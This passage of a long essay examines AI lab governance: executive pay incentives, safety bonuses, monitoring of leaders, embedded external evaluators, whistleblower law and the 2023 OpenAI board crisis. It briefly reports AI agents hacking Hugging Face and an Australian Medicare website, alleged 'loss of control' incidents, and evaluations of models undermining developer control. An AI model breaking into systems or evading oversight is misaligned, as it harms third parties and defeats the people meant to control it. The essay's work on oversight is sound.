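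Annual totals can mislead because they value shares when the company grants them. In February and July 2026 the board gave Amodei another 2.9 million restricted shares and 1.4 million options to buy shares at $17.66. At the offer price of $83, these awards were together worth about $335 million. That is less than 2 per cent of his listed holding, so the holding gives him a much stronger interest in the share price than any recent award does.

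According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options*, Anthropic says its executives' stock should align them with "long-term shareholder value". The restricted stock depended on continued service and on the company's share registration taking effect. Postponing the listing for safety reasons would therefore have delayed the executives' own shares. Neither NDTV Profit nor Financial Express mentions any safety condition in its account of the executives' pay.

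Other companies that build AI offer larger rewards for growth, such as SpaceX's stock awards for Elon Musk. Several Meta executives could earn nearly $1 billion each if they hit goals on the way to a $9 trillion valuation (Zillman, 2026, *Meta executives could earn nearly $1 billion each if they hit goals*). OpenAI is still unlisted, so it doesn't have to publish its executives' contracts. No leading lab has announced that its chief executive will lose substantial pay for releasing a model that fails a safety test.

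Companies elsewhere have begun to include AI in executive bonuses, but mostly to encourage its use. Pearl Meyer's *AI in Incentive Plans* found 58 such companies among about 2,500 that reported to shareholders in 2026. Their goals concerned adoption, efficiency or business results. One industrial company replaced the environmental and social goals in its annual bonus with a measure of how much its staff used AI.

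OpenAI once had a rule that weakened the financial incentive to race. From 2019, its for-profit subsidiary limited what investors and employees could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

A cap of this kind can make a gamble less attractive. Suppose a cautious plan would make an investor's stake worth 80 times the original investment, while a reckless one has an even chance of making it worth 200 times or nothing. Without a cap, the reckless plan is better on average, at 100 times the investment. With a cap of 100 times, its average falls to 50. An investor who had already reached the cap would lose no money from a delay, as long as the stake didn't fall below it.

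But the cap did not change the incentives of anyone whose returns were far below it. If the cautious plan were worth 10 and the reckless one had an even chance of yielding 40 or nothing, the reckless plan would be worth 20 on average, with or without a cap above 40. Investors who bought in later at higher prices were also less likely to earn a high multiple of their investment. OpenAI removed the cap in its October 2025 restructuring and gave investors and employees ordinary shares, so each further rise in the company's value now makes them richer.

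### Does money drive out motivation?

A safety bonus could also weaken a leader's existing wish to be careful, an effect economists call crowding out. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) reports an example from ten day-care centres in Israel, six of which began to fine parents who collected their children late. Late pickups roughly doubled at those six, and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents seem to have stopped thinking of lateness as an imposition on the staff and started treating it as a service they could buy.

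*The Cost of Price Incentives* (Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee, 1997) reports a survey in a Swiss community that the authorities were considering as a site for a nuclear waste store. About half the residents surveyed said they would accept it. When the researchers added an offer of yearly compensation, support fell to about a quarter. Some residents had apparently seen acceptance as a civic duty, and the money may also have made them think the store was more dangerous.

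Payments do not always have this effect. Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim studied thousands of American blood drives in *Will There Be Blood?* (2012) and found that gifts such as T-shirts and coupons brought in more donors, and that larger gifts attracted more. Some of these donors would otherwise have gone to a nearby drive, but the gifts did not put people off giving.

The size of the payment may explain part of the difference. In the simple model of motivated agents, effort equals the bonus plus the value the agent places on success. Suppose this value is 0.6 and offering any bonus reduces it by 0.3. A bonus of 0.1 then lowers effort from 0.6 to 0.4, while a bonus of 0.5 raises it to 0.8. In another experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini, pupils collecting for charity raised the most when unpaid, less when they could keep 10 per cent and the least when they could keep 1 per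 cent.

These studies involved parents, donors and schoolchildren, so they are weak evidence about people who already own billions of dollars in shares. Still, the day-care result suggests that if a board deducts $5 million from a leader's bonus for skipping a safety test, the leader may come to see $5 million as the price of skipping it. A rule against releasing untested models doesn't put a price on skipping the test, provided the board enforces it.

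Anthropic has worried about money too, and has been asking job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero, according to Fore (2026), *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*. Boyd can give a good answer as easily as Ames can. The company would learn more by offering candidates a choice between more stock and more salary, though a preference for salary might only show that they dislike risk.

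### Flat pay, long vesting and rewards for process

Flat pay is the simplest option for a leader who has no large stake and already wants to protect the mission. Anthropic pays the chair of its Long-Term Benefit Trust a fixed annual fee, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Anthropic's outside directors, by contrast, will get $100,000 a year in cash and $325,000 in stock, so about three-quarters of their basic pay will depend on the share price.

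Flat pay would change little for a founder with billions in shares, but the board can at least avoid adding to the pressure to release products quickly. If it has promised an award for reaching a revenue target by a certain date, it can agree to move the date whenever an independent safety committee orders a delay. It should not let the leader decide which delays count, because a leader who wants the award could claim that any late product was delayed for safety.

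Long vesting makes executives wait years before they fully own their shares. If vesting depends on time alone, the board doesn't have to set a numerical safety target. Long vesting has become easier for listed companies to adopt. ISS, which advises large investors on how to vote, used to expect most executive share awards to depend on performance targets. Since the 2026 season it has counted long time-based vesting in a company's favour, for example over five years or more, according to A&O Shearman's *Rogue Wave Or Shifting Current* (2026). Norway's sovereign wealth fund has also criticised performance targets as complex and easy for boards to adjust.

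Competition for staff pushes labs towards shorter vesting. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that OpenAI has let new employees receive their stock options sooner. If an executive values money a year away at 80 per cent of money today, $10 million in seven years is worth about $2.1 million now. To match $10 million in immediate pay, a lab would have to promise nearly $48 million in seven years. An executive who discounts the future by 5 per cent a year would need about $14 million, so long vesting tends to attract patient people as well as those who expect the company to avoid disaster.

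Long vesting also punishes people who resign in protest. A safety researcher with four years of unvested shares has a strong reason to keep quiet. Anthropic's new severance agreements give its top executives an extra year of vesting if they resign for "good reason". A board could offer such agreements to more people and define being overruled on a serious safety objection as a good reason. An independent reviewer could reject claims made only for the money.

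Rewards for process pay a leader for steps that others can check, instead of for the absence of disaster. The accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 includes several such steps. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that it calls for internal controls on companies' models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The accord is voluntary and does not mention pay, but a board could tie a leader's bonus to whether the outside auditor had full access and the committee received every report on time.

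A bonus that depends on passing an audit can be much smaller than one that depends on avoiding a catastrophe. Suppose giving outside testers six full weeks with a model costs the leader $4 million, and an auditor would notice a shortened test 80 per cent of the time. A $5 million bonus that the leader loses if the auditor finds a shortened test is enough, because the leader's expected loss from shortening it is 0.8 × $5 million, or $4 million. The comparable bonus for avoiding a catastrophe was $100 billion, because carelessness changed the leader's chance of being paid by only a tenth of a percentage point.

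Anthropic's board could tie leaders' pay to safety through its existing committees. KSL and Financial Express report that Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, chairs the board's compensation committee and sits on its safety and risk committee. He could bring the safety committee's findings into decisions about pay.

Process rewards bring back the teachers' problem, because a leader can complete every listed test and neglect the dangers that nobody listed. A board can limit this by letting outside testers choose some of the tests, and by making any bonus conditional on the process instead of paying per test. Even full and honest testing only gives the board information. If the model fails, Boyd can collect his $5 million for testing it properly and still argue for its release.

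## Monitoring what leaders do

A $5 million testing bonus deters Boyd from shortening a test only if an auditor is likely to notice. If nobody checks, he can cut the test from six weeks to six days, collect the bonus and tell the directors that the test went well. Monitoring raises the chance of catching him, and a board can use it even on a founder it did not choose.

### When concealment pays

Suppose a leader gains G by hiding a failed test and loses L if the board finds out, and the chance of discovery is p. Hiding the test does not pay if

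p × L ≥ G

Gary Becker applied this reasoning to criminals in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). If the leader would gain $10 million by hiding the test and lose $50 million if discovered, the chance of discovery must be at least 20 per cent to deter them.

This assumes that the board punishes every concealment it discovers. If the directors act on only one discovery in four, perhaps because they fear losing their leader, the average loss on discovery falls to $12.5 million and the chance of discovery has to be 80 per cent to deter the leader. If they act on one in six, the average loss is about $8.3 million, and even certain discovery would not deter the leader. Better monitoring would still help, because the board could learn of the failed test in time to stop the release.

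*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that only about a third of frauds at large American companies come to light. The estimate is based on former clients of Arthur Andersen, because they came under unusually close scrutiny after the audit firm collapsed in 2002. If a leader has a one-in-three chance of being caught, the loss needed to deter misconduct is at least three times the gain. A board can arrange that when the gain is $10 million, but would struggle to when the gain is control of a trillion-dollar company.

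Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979) gives a rule for deciding what to monitor. Its informativeness principle holds that a contract should take account of any measure that reveals something about the agent's conduct beyond what the existing measures already show. If a board has the full results of a safety test, it learns nothing more from the leader's summary of them about how carefully the lab ran the test. It does learn more from a log showing that the testers had six days instead of six weeks, even if the model passed. Comparing the lab with others also helps, because a late release reveals little about a leader's caution if a chip shortage delayed every lab that month.

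### What reaches the directors

Outside directors work part-time, and the leader usually decides what goes on the agenda, who presents it and how much detail the directors see. Bad news can fail to reach them even if nobody lies. Suppose the head of testing condenses a long report for the chief executive, who condenses it again for the board. If each of them leaves out a given fault 30 per cent of the time, the directors hear about it only 49 per cent of the time. Former OpenAI directors say that Altman deliberately kept things from them, though he denies trying to deceive the board.

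A stricter board may learn even less from its chief executive. In *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira argue that a chief executive who shares information gets better advice from the directors but also makes it easier for them to interfere. One who expects a lot of interference therefore shares less, and Adams and Ferreira show that shareholders can sometimes do better with a friendlier board. A friendlier board is a poor solution for a lab whose directors are there to stop dangerous releases, so those directors need information that does not pass through the leader.

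Such information can come from internal auditors, staff, outside evaluators and legally required incident reports. Suppose these have a 20, 30, 25 and 10 per cent chance, respectively, of revealing a hidden test. If they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.75 × 0.9, or about 62 per cent. But if all four rely on one database and Boyd can delete the result from it, he can prevent all of them from revealing the test.

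### Auditors who answer to the board

Internal auditors are employees who check whether their company follows its own rules. Cynthia Cooper ran internal audit at WorldCom, an American telephone company. In *Extraordinary Circumstances* (2008), she describes how her team found that the company had disguised running costs as investments. Her boss, the finance chief Scott Sullivan, asked her to postpone the audit. She went to the chairman of the board's audit committee instead. In June 2002 WorldCom admitted misstating its accounts by $3.8 billion and dismissed Sullivan.

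At an AI lab, internal auditors could find a skipped test, an altered log or a fault left out of a summary. They would find it harder to judge whether the tests were good enough, unless some of the auditors were AI researchers. A board committee should appoint the head of audit, set their pay and approve any dismissal, since few people will be as willing as Cooper was to investigate someone who can sack them.

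### Staff who speak up

Staff can tell directors about things that logs don't record, such as a manager hinting that a test had better come out well. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies. Employees revealed 17 per cent of them, auditors 10 per cent and the main financial regulator 7 per cent. In 82 per cent of the cases where the employee was named, that person said they were fired, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed as a result.

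Fear of punishment can silence a whole team. Suppose five people know about a hidden test and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of telling the board. The chance that at least one does is 41 per cent. If they see a colleague punished and each person's chance falls to 2 per cent, the chance that anyone tells the board falls to just under 10 per cent.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most powerful models from punishing employees responsible for managing the gravest risks if they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of SB 53. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and pass its reports to their officers and directors at least every quarter, except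 any whom a report accuses.

That gives directors a source the leader does not control, but it covers a narrow group. An engineer outside the safety team who notices a deleted log may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 protects reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not to private evaluators.

A dispute at OpenAI shows why that omission matters. In autumn 2026 the company fired three employees for what it called "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues feared speaking and feared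 that the company would search their personal phones. A company has to protect its secrets, and outsiders cannot tell whether these dismissals were fair. But staff who believe Balesni's account will say less to evaluators, even if OpenAI is right.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Outside evaluators used to test a model mostly when it was finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that some of the worst dangers may arise long before release, while a lab is using a model internally. Others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of a model. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the lab and can examine both internal use and company procedures, which tests of a finished model miss.

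In September 2026 Amodei pledged to bring such evaluators into Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the evaluators can follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys its models, and verify that it keeps its safety commitments. A board could use such evaluators to find out whether its leader delayed a model when the company's rules required it.

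Anthropic has begun to carry out its pledge. On 15 October, it said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre Claude a METR* reports that six METR employees will get access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic staff may share almost anything with them except user data, legal matters and details of how the models are built. Anthropic can ask METR to black out passages, but only in categories the two agreed on beforehand.

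Anthropic's first choice of evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, raises more doubt. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. Evaluators argue in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Suppose Accenture expected to earn $100 million from the joint business and thought a harsh report would lower its chance of keeping that income by 10 percentage points. The report would cost it $10 million in expected income, whatever its staff thought of the model. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though labs give it free use of their models.

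Outside reviewers can find weaknesses in a lab's risk reports. In May, METR (2026) published a review of part of an Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how staff used its models, and METR thought the sample and questions were too weak to reveal much about the overall risk. A director without technical training could easily have missed this weakness.

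In November METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR had interviewed staff and used internal data that Anthropic provided over about eleven weeks, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Amodei called for a slower pace while the review was under way, which is compatible with its finding because he wants the whole industry to slow down together. The review still gives directors a measure of the lab's speed that does not come from him. Readers outside the company have to take more on trust. "We redacted a lot," Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and would have helped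 others go faster, and said that the review was separate from the embedded evaluators.

### How far OpenAI has gone

OpenAI's programme is narrower than Altman's promise. On 16 November the company named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table shows what each will examine.

| Assessor | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
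| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | One training run; the scope of a second, broader study is still open |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks, starting in early December |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request to see more. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In *OpenAI Somewhat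 Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the four projects but points out that none checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. A company that has just suffered security failures also has reason to be careful about whom it lets in. But extra access may not help much if the company chooses what evaluators see. Suppose traces of a hidden fault appear in ten of a lab's thousands of records. Evaluators who read a random fifth of the records have an 89 per cent chance of seeing at least one trace (1 − 0.8^10), but they may see none if the leader chooses which fifth they read.

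Outside investigators may also have little time. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated on site. They got two days at first and six in the end. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that there was so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only for the last visit, after the researchers had noticed gaps. The researchers praised the access they eventually got. They also said that the risk of discouraging labs from inviting evaluators after future incidents had influenced how they wrote and edited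 their report.

The labs and evaluators have argued most about publication. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters, which relied on unnamed sources. Anthropic said this was not accurate for all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish. But it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it only removes confidential information and was not seeking the right to approve whole reports.

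Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also bring the committee complaints about access. The committee could then learn of a fault that the leader had left out of his own reports, even though the public could not. How much it learns depends on whether its members read the complete findings and question the evaluators without the leader present.

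Even with full access, evaluators cannot reliably predict how a model will behave outside the test, as Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Evaluators can more easily establish whether a leader ran a promised test than whether a model that passed it is safe.

### The accord and the audit law

Reuters reports that the White House accord, with its outside auditor and board committee, is one page long and does not say how the reviews should work. OpenAI presents its four pilots as support for its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That claim is fair because the accord calls for much less than Altman promised. A board committee relies on what others tell it, so its value depends on who reports to it and whether the leader edits the reports first.

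Illinois has an audit law for AI developers, SB 315. A legal duty to be audited means that a leader who expects a bad result cannot simply call off the audit, but it does not guarantee that the auditor will be honest.

The best evidence on how to get honest audits comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire outside auditors to measure their emissions, but each factory chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment that changed this for a random group of factories. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors working under these rules were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less.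 Illinois or the accord's signatories could copy all three rules, though measurements of an AI model are harder to repeat than measurements of a factory's emissions.

### The Medicare intrusion

Directors and governments also need to hear when something has gone wrong. According to ITPro, OpenAI's agents hacked an Australian government website, and the company has admitted several such incidents, including this one. The hack involved Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI did not tell the government straight away.

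The delay could mean that OpenAI did not know what its agents had done, or that it knew and waited. To find out which, a board should ask when the intrusion happened, when the first employee recognised it, when the leader heard, when the directors heard and when the company warned Australia. Suppose the delay was sixty days. If staff took fifty-five days to notice the intrusion, the lab needs better monitoring of its agents. If they noticed on the fifth day and management took another fifty-five to warn Australia, the lab needs a deadline for disclosure, and the board has learned something about its leader. A few days to confirm the facts would be reasonable in either case.

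SB 53 sets reporting deadlines, but might not have covered this case. A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within fifteen days of discovering it, and must alert an appropriate authority within twenty-four hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires that someone was hurt or that a catastrophe occurred, though it also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. An intrusion that injured nobody could fall outside this definition. Even if an incident were reported to California, the report would not necessarily reach Australia. And because the fifteen days begin at discovery, a lab that monitors its agents poorly has longer to report.

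California is suing OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of eighty incidents showing a "loss of control", and blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. No court has ruled on these claims yet, but OpenAI's directors can already compare the state's list with the incidents that management reported to them at the time.

### Verifying conduct instead of trusting a person

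Some people who have overseen AI labs conclude that safety should not depend on a leader's character. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who left OpenAI's board after Altman's return, wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They wanted governments to regulate the labs. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) asks the world to judge every AI developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He adds that his joining neither endorses nor criticises OpenAI's safety practices.

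Monitoring what leaders do has a large advantage over searching for a committed leader. Ames and Boyd can make the same promise, but if only one of them ran a test, only that one can produce its log. Monitoring also still works if Ames changes after ten years in office. And it allows rival labs to agree on a slowdown without trusting each other's chief executives, if evaluators can check both labs.

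The usual reply is that nobody can write a rule for every situation. Suppose a leader faces twenty dangerous decisions, and well-monitored rules cover eighteen. Boyd, who would have got all twenty wrong if left alone, now gets only two wrong. That is a large improvement, but the remaining two are likely to involve new kinds of danger, because people write rules about dangers they already know. Ames would try to handle those two well without being told. Boyd would do whatever suited him, and the auditor would find no violation.

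A leader's motives also affect how much anyone can verify. Leaders invited the embedded evaluators into the labs and decided how much they could see. A committed leader will point out a danger the evaluators have overlooked, while an uncommitted one will answer only the question they asked. Christiano could reply that outsiders can check whether a lab is open, and that a refusal to give access is itself evidence about the lab. But refusal would be a weak signal if every lab refused, which is why a legal duty to give access matters more than an invitation. A board therefore has good reason to put verification ahead of character when the dangers are familiar. It still has to care who the leader is, because someone has to deal with the unfamiliar dangers.

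### The hidden costs of control

Monitoring might also make a committed leader less willing to do more than the rules require. Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested this idea in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). One student, the agent, received 120 points and decided how many to give to another student, the principal, who received two points for each one given. Before the agent chose, the principal could set a minimum or leave the decision free.

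When the principal could impose a minimum of 10 points, agents left free gave 23 on average, while those under the minimum gave 17.5. The gap was wider with a minimum of 5, when free agents gave about 25 points and restricted agents gave 12. It largely disappeared with a minimum of 20, because the higher minimum made up for the lost goodwill. Most agents who reacted badly said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom.

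A board's best policy therefore depends on which leader it thinks it has. Suppose Ames would give 40 points without a minimum and 20 with a minimum of 10, while Boyd would give nothing without the minimum and 10 with it. At even odds, the board expects 20 points without the minimum and 15 with it. The minimum is better if the chance that the leader is Ames is below one in three.

Later experiments found a smaller effect. Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the treatments with low and medium minimums on 476 people in *Hidden Costs of Control* (2012). Many agents again gave less when controlled, but usually not by enough to leave the principal significantly worse off. *Does Monitoring Decrease Work Effort?* (2008), by David Dickinson and Marie-Claire Villeval, found that most people worked harder when monitored. Monitoring damaged motivation only above a certain intensity,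 and mainly when the two sides knew each other. *Legitimacy of Control* (2011), by Wendelin Schnedler and Radovan Vadovic, found that people resented control less when it was not aimed specifically at them.

The subjects were students dividing small sums, and a lab's board has a further reason to accept some resentment. In the experiment, an extra point from a generous agent made up for a missing point from a selfish one. At a lab, Ames's extra care with one model does not undo a disaster Boyd causes with another, so the board should worry more about the worst conduct than the average. The board can also reduce resentment by writing the monitoring rules before it chooses a leader and applying them to everyone who holds the post. Every airline captain flies with a cockpit voice recorder, so captains do not take it as an insult.

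## Dismissal and whether the threat is believed

A board that catches its leader hiding a failed test can cut his bonus, but a founder with billions in shares would hardly notice. Losing the post would hurt him far more. Suppose running the lab is worth $1 billion to Boyd, and hiding the result lets him avoid the six-month delay, which would cost him $40 million. He is better off being honest if hiding the result carries at least a 4 per cent chance of losing the job for good.

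A board may struggle to give Boyd even that chance of losing his job. It has to discover the hidden result, vote to dismiss him and make the dismissal last. If it discovers one hidden result in three and would then vote to dismiss him half the time, at least 24 per cent of dismissals have to last to deter him. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and agreed within five days to take him back. If Boyd concludes from this that only one dismissal in twenty would last, his chance of losing the job falls below 1 per cent, and he hides the result.

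### Punishing a leader or choosing a better one

In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (1999), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways voters can use an election. They can punish a politician for doing badly, which gives incumbents a reason to do well, or they can choose the candidate they expect to do best from now on. If all politicians were alike, voters would lose nothing by punishing an incumbent, since the replacement would be just as good. But if politicians differ even slightly, voters do better on election day by choosing the candidate they expect to perform best. They will then keep an incumbent who broke a promise if the challenger looks worse, and an incumbent who foresees this has less reason to keep promises.

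A lab's board has the same difficulty. Suppose the directors think their leader has a 60 per cent chance of being committed to safety and a successor would have a 40 per cent chance. A committed leader is worth $10 billion more to the mission than an uncommitted one, and replacing the leader costs the mission $1 billion in disruption. Replacement is therefore worthwhile only if the successor's chance is more than ten percentage points higher than the leader's.

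Suppose the board forbids releasing a model before the full tests are complete. A committed leader breaks this rule 10 per cent of the time, by honest mistake, and an uncommitted one breaks it 30 per cent of the time. When the directors discover a breach, their estimate of the chance that the leader is committed falls from 60 to 33 per cent. The chance for a successor is 40 per cent, but the difference is too small to justify the disruption, so they keep a leader who is probably uncommitted.

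If uncommitted leaders broke the rule every time, a breach would lower the board's confidence in the leader to 13 per cent, and the board would dismiss him. An uncommitted leader therefore has to hold back, but only enough to make a breach so weak as evidence against him that the board would forgive it. The table shows how often he can break the rule before the board would rather replace him.

| Successor's chance of being committed | Cost of disruption | How often an uncommitted leader can break the rule |
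|---|---|---|
| 40% | $1 billion | 35% |
| 60% | $1 billion | 15% |
| 40% | $3 billion | Every time |
| 60% | $3 billion | 35% |

A leader who makes himself hard to replace therefore makes his dismissal more disruptive, so he can break rules with less risk of being fired. He can do this innocently, by being very good at his job.

The two aims can also conflict when the leader has done nothing wrong. Suppose a year passes without a breach and the board's confidence that its leader is committed rises to about 68 per cent. Then someone becomes available who has an 80 per cent chance of being committed. Looking ahead, the board should replace its leader, but the next leader will learn that good conduct doesn't protect them from dismissal.

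### Formal and real authority

Even directors who want to dismiss their leader may be unable to. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the legal right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In the paper's model, a subordinate gains real authority by being better informed than the superior. A superior who hasn't studied the options usually does best to approve what the subordinate proposes, as long as their aims overlap enough.

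Suppose a board understands a release decision well enough to make up its own mind 20 per cent of the time, while the leader understands it 90 per cent of the time. The board then decides 20 per cent of cases, and the leader in effect decides another 72 per cent (0.8 × 0.9), although the board has the right to overrule him in all of them. The directors could study harder, but Aghion and Tirole show that a subordinate who expects to be overruled puts less effort into finding good proposals.

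A leader's real authority can also come from the people who would leave with him if he were dismissed. Directors can remove a chief executive, but they can't compel researchers to stay, investors to keep funding the lab or customers to renew. Suppose a board values what its lab does for the mission at 80 under the present leader, at 90 under a better one with the staff intact, and at 5 if most of the staff leave. Dismissal is then worthwhile only if the chance of a mass departure is below about 12 per cent. The directors also have to consider where the staff would go. If they all follow the leader to a company with no mission to protect, he and they will build much the same models there, outside the board's supervision.

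### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's board then consisted of three insiders (Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever) and three outsiders (Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs Quora). On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, which had hindered their work, and that they no longer had confidence in his ability to lead. They gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned the same day.

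According to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*, OpenAI's directors could dismiss Altman only because the company's unusual structure gave them no duty to increase shareholders' profits. Altman had helped to design that structure. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, learned of the decision shortly before the public did.

The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Over the weekend she joined the effort to bring Altman back, and on Sunday night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. Within hours Satya Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new AI research group at Microsoft.

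On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow the two men unless the directors resigned and reinstated them. Microsoft had assured the staff it had jobs for everyone. Sutskever also signed, and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him.

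Investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. An employee with $2 million in shares who expected the price to halve stood to lose $1 million if Altman stayed dismissed. Many employees also admired Altman, and the directors had given them no reason to change their minds.

The letter does not show how many people would have left. Business Insider reported the following month that many had not wanted to work for Microsoft and that some had felt pressure to sign. Once most of a team has signed, anyone who refuses stands out, so people who would have stayed signed alongside people who would have left. The directors had a few days to guess how many were in each group. With a 12 per cent limit like the one in the example, they would have had to be very confident that the staff were bluffing. Microsoft's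 offer made that hard to believe, because the staff could all move there together and Microsoft already had extensive rights to use OpenAI's technology.

Altman's part in the reversal is disputed. He says he was going to accept his dismissal until others fought back. The New Yorker article that Zvi quotes describes him flying home to San Francisco and setting up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile". Altman recalled telling people there to relax, but added that his phone records show he was on calls for more than twelve hours a day. Zvi thinks this does not fit the claim that others had to persuade him.

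### The directors' reasons

Zvi reports that Sutskever assembled seventy pages of Slack messages to show why Altman and Brockman should not be running OpenAI. In his 2025 deposition, Sutskever said he had written a 52-page memo on Altman at the other directors' request. The memo alleged a consistent pattern of lying, and much of its material came from Murati. Sutskever had not checked all of it with the people concerned, and said he had since learned to treat second-hand knowledge as a reason to investigate further.

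Toner gave examples in a May 2024 podcast interview. She said the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said he had tried to remove her after the CSET paper. Altman said he disagreed with her recollection of events. OpenAI had maintained that he had no financial interest in the fund.

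The New Yorker article gives another example from India, where Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT without completing a required safety review. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. McCauley heard about it when an employee took her aside as she left the meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach". A safety-minded board should worry most about this kind of omission, because directors cannot ask about a release they have never heard of. But a single omission could be an oversight, which is why the directors put so much weight on a pattern.

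Staff heard almost none of this in November 2023. The directors wanted to protect the people who had confided in them, and they kept their plan secret because they feared Altman would organise against them. Sutskever testified that he hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way. He also said the process was rushed and the board inexperienced.

### The review and the trial

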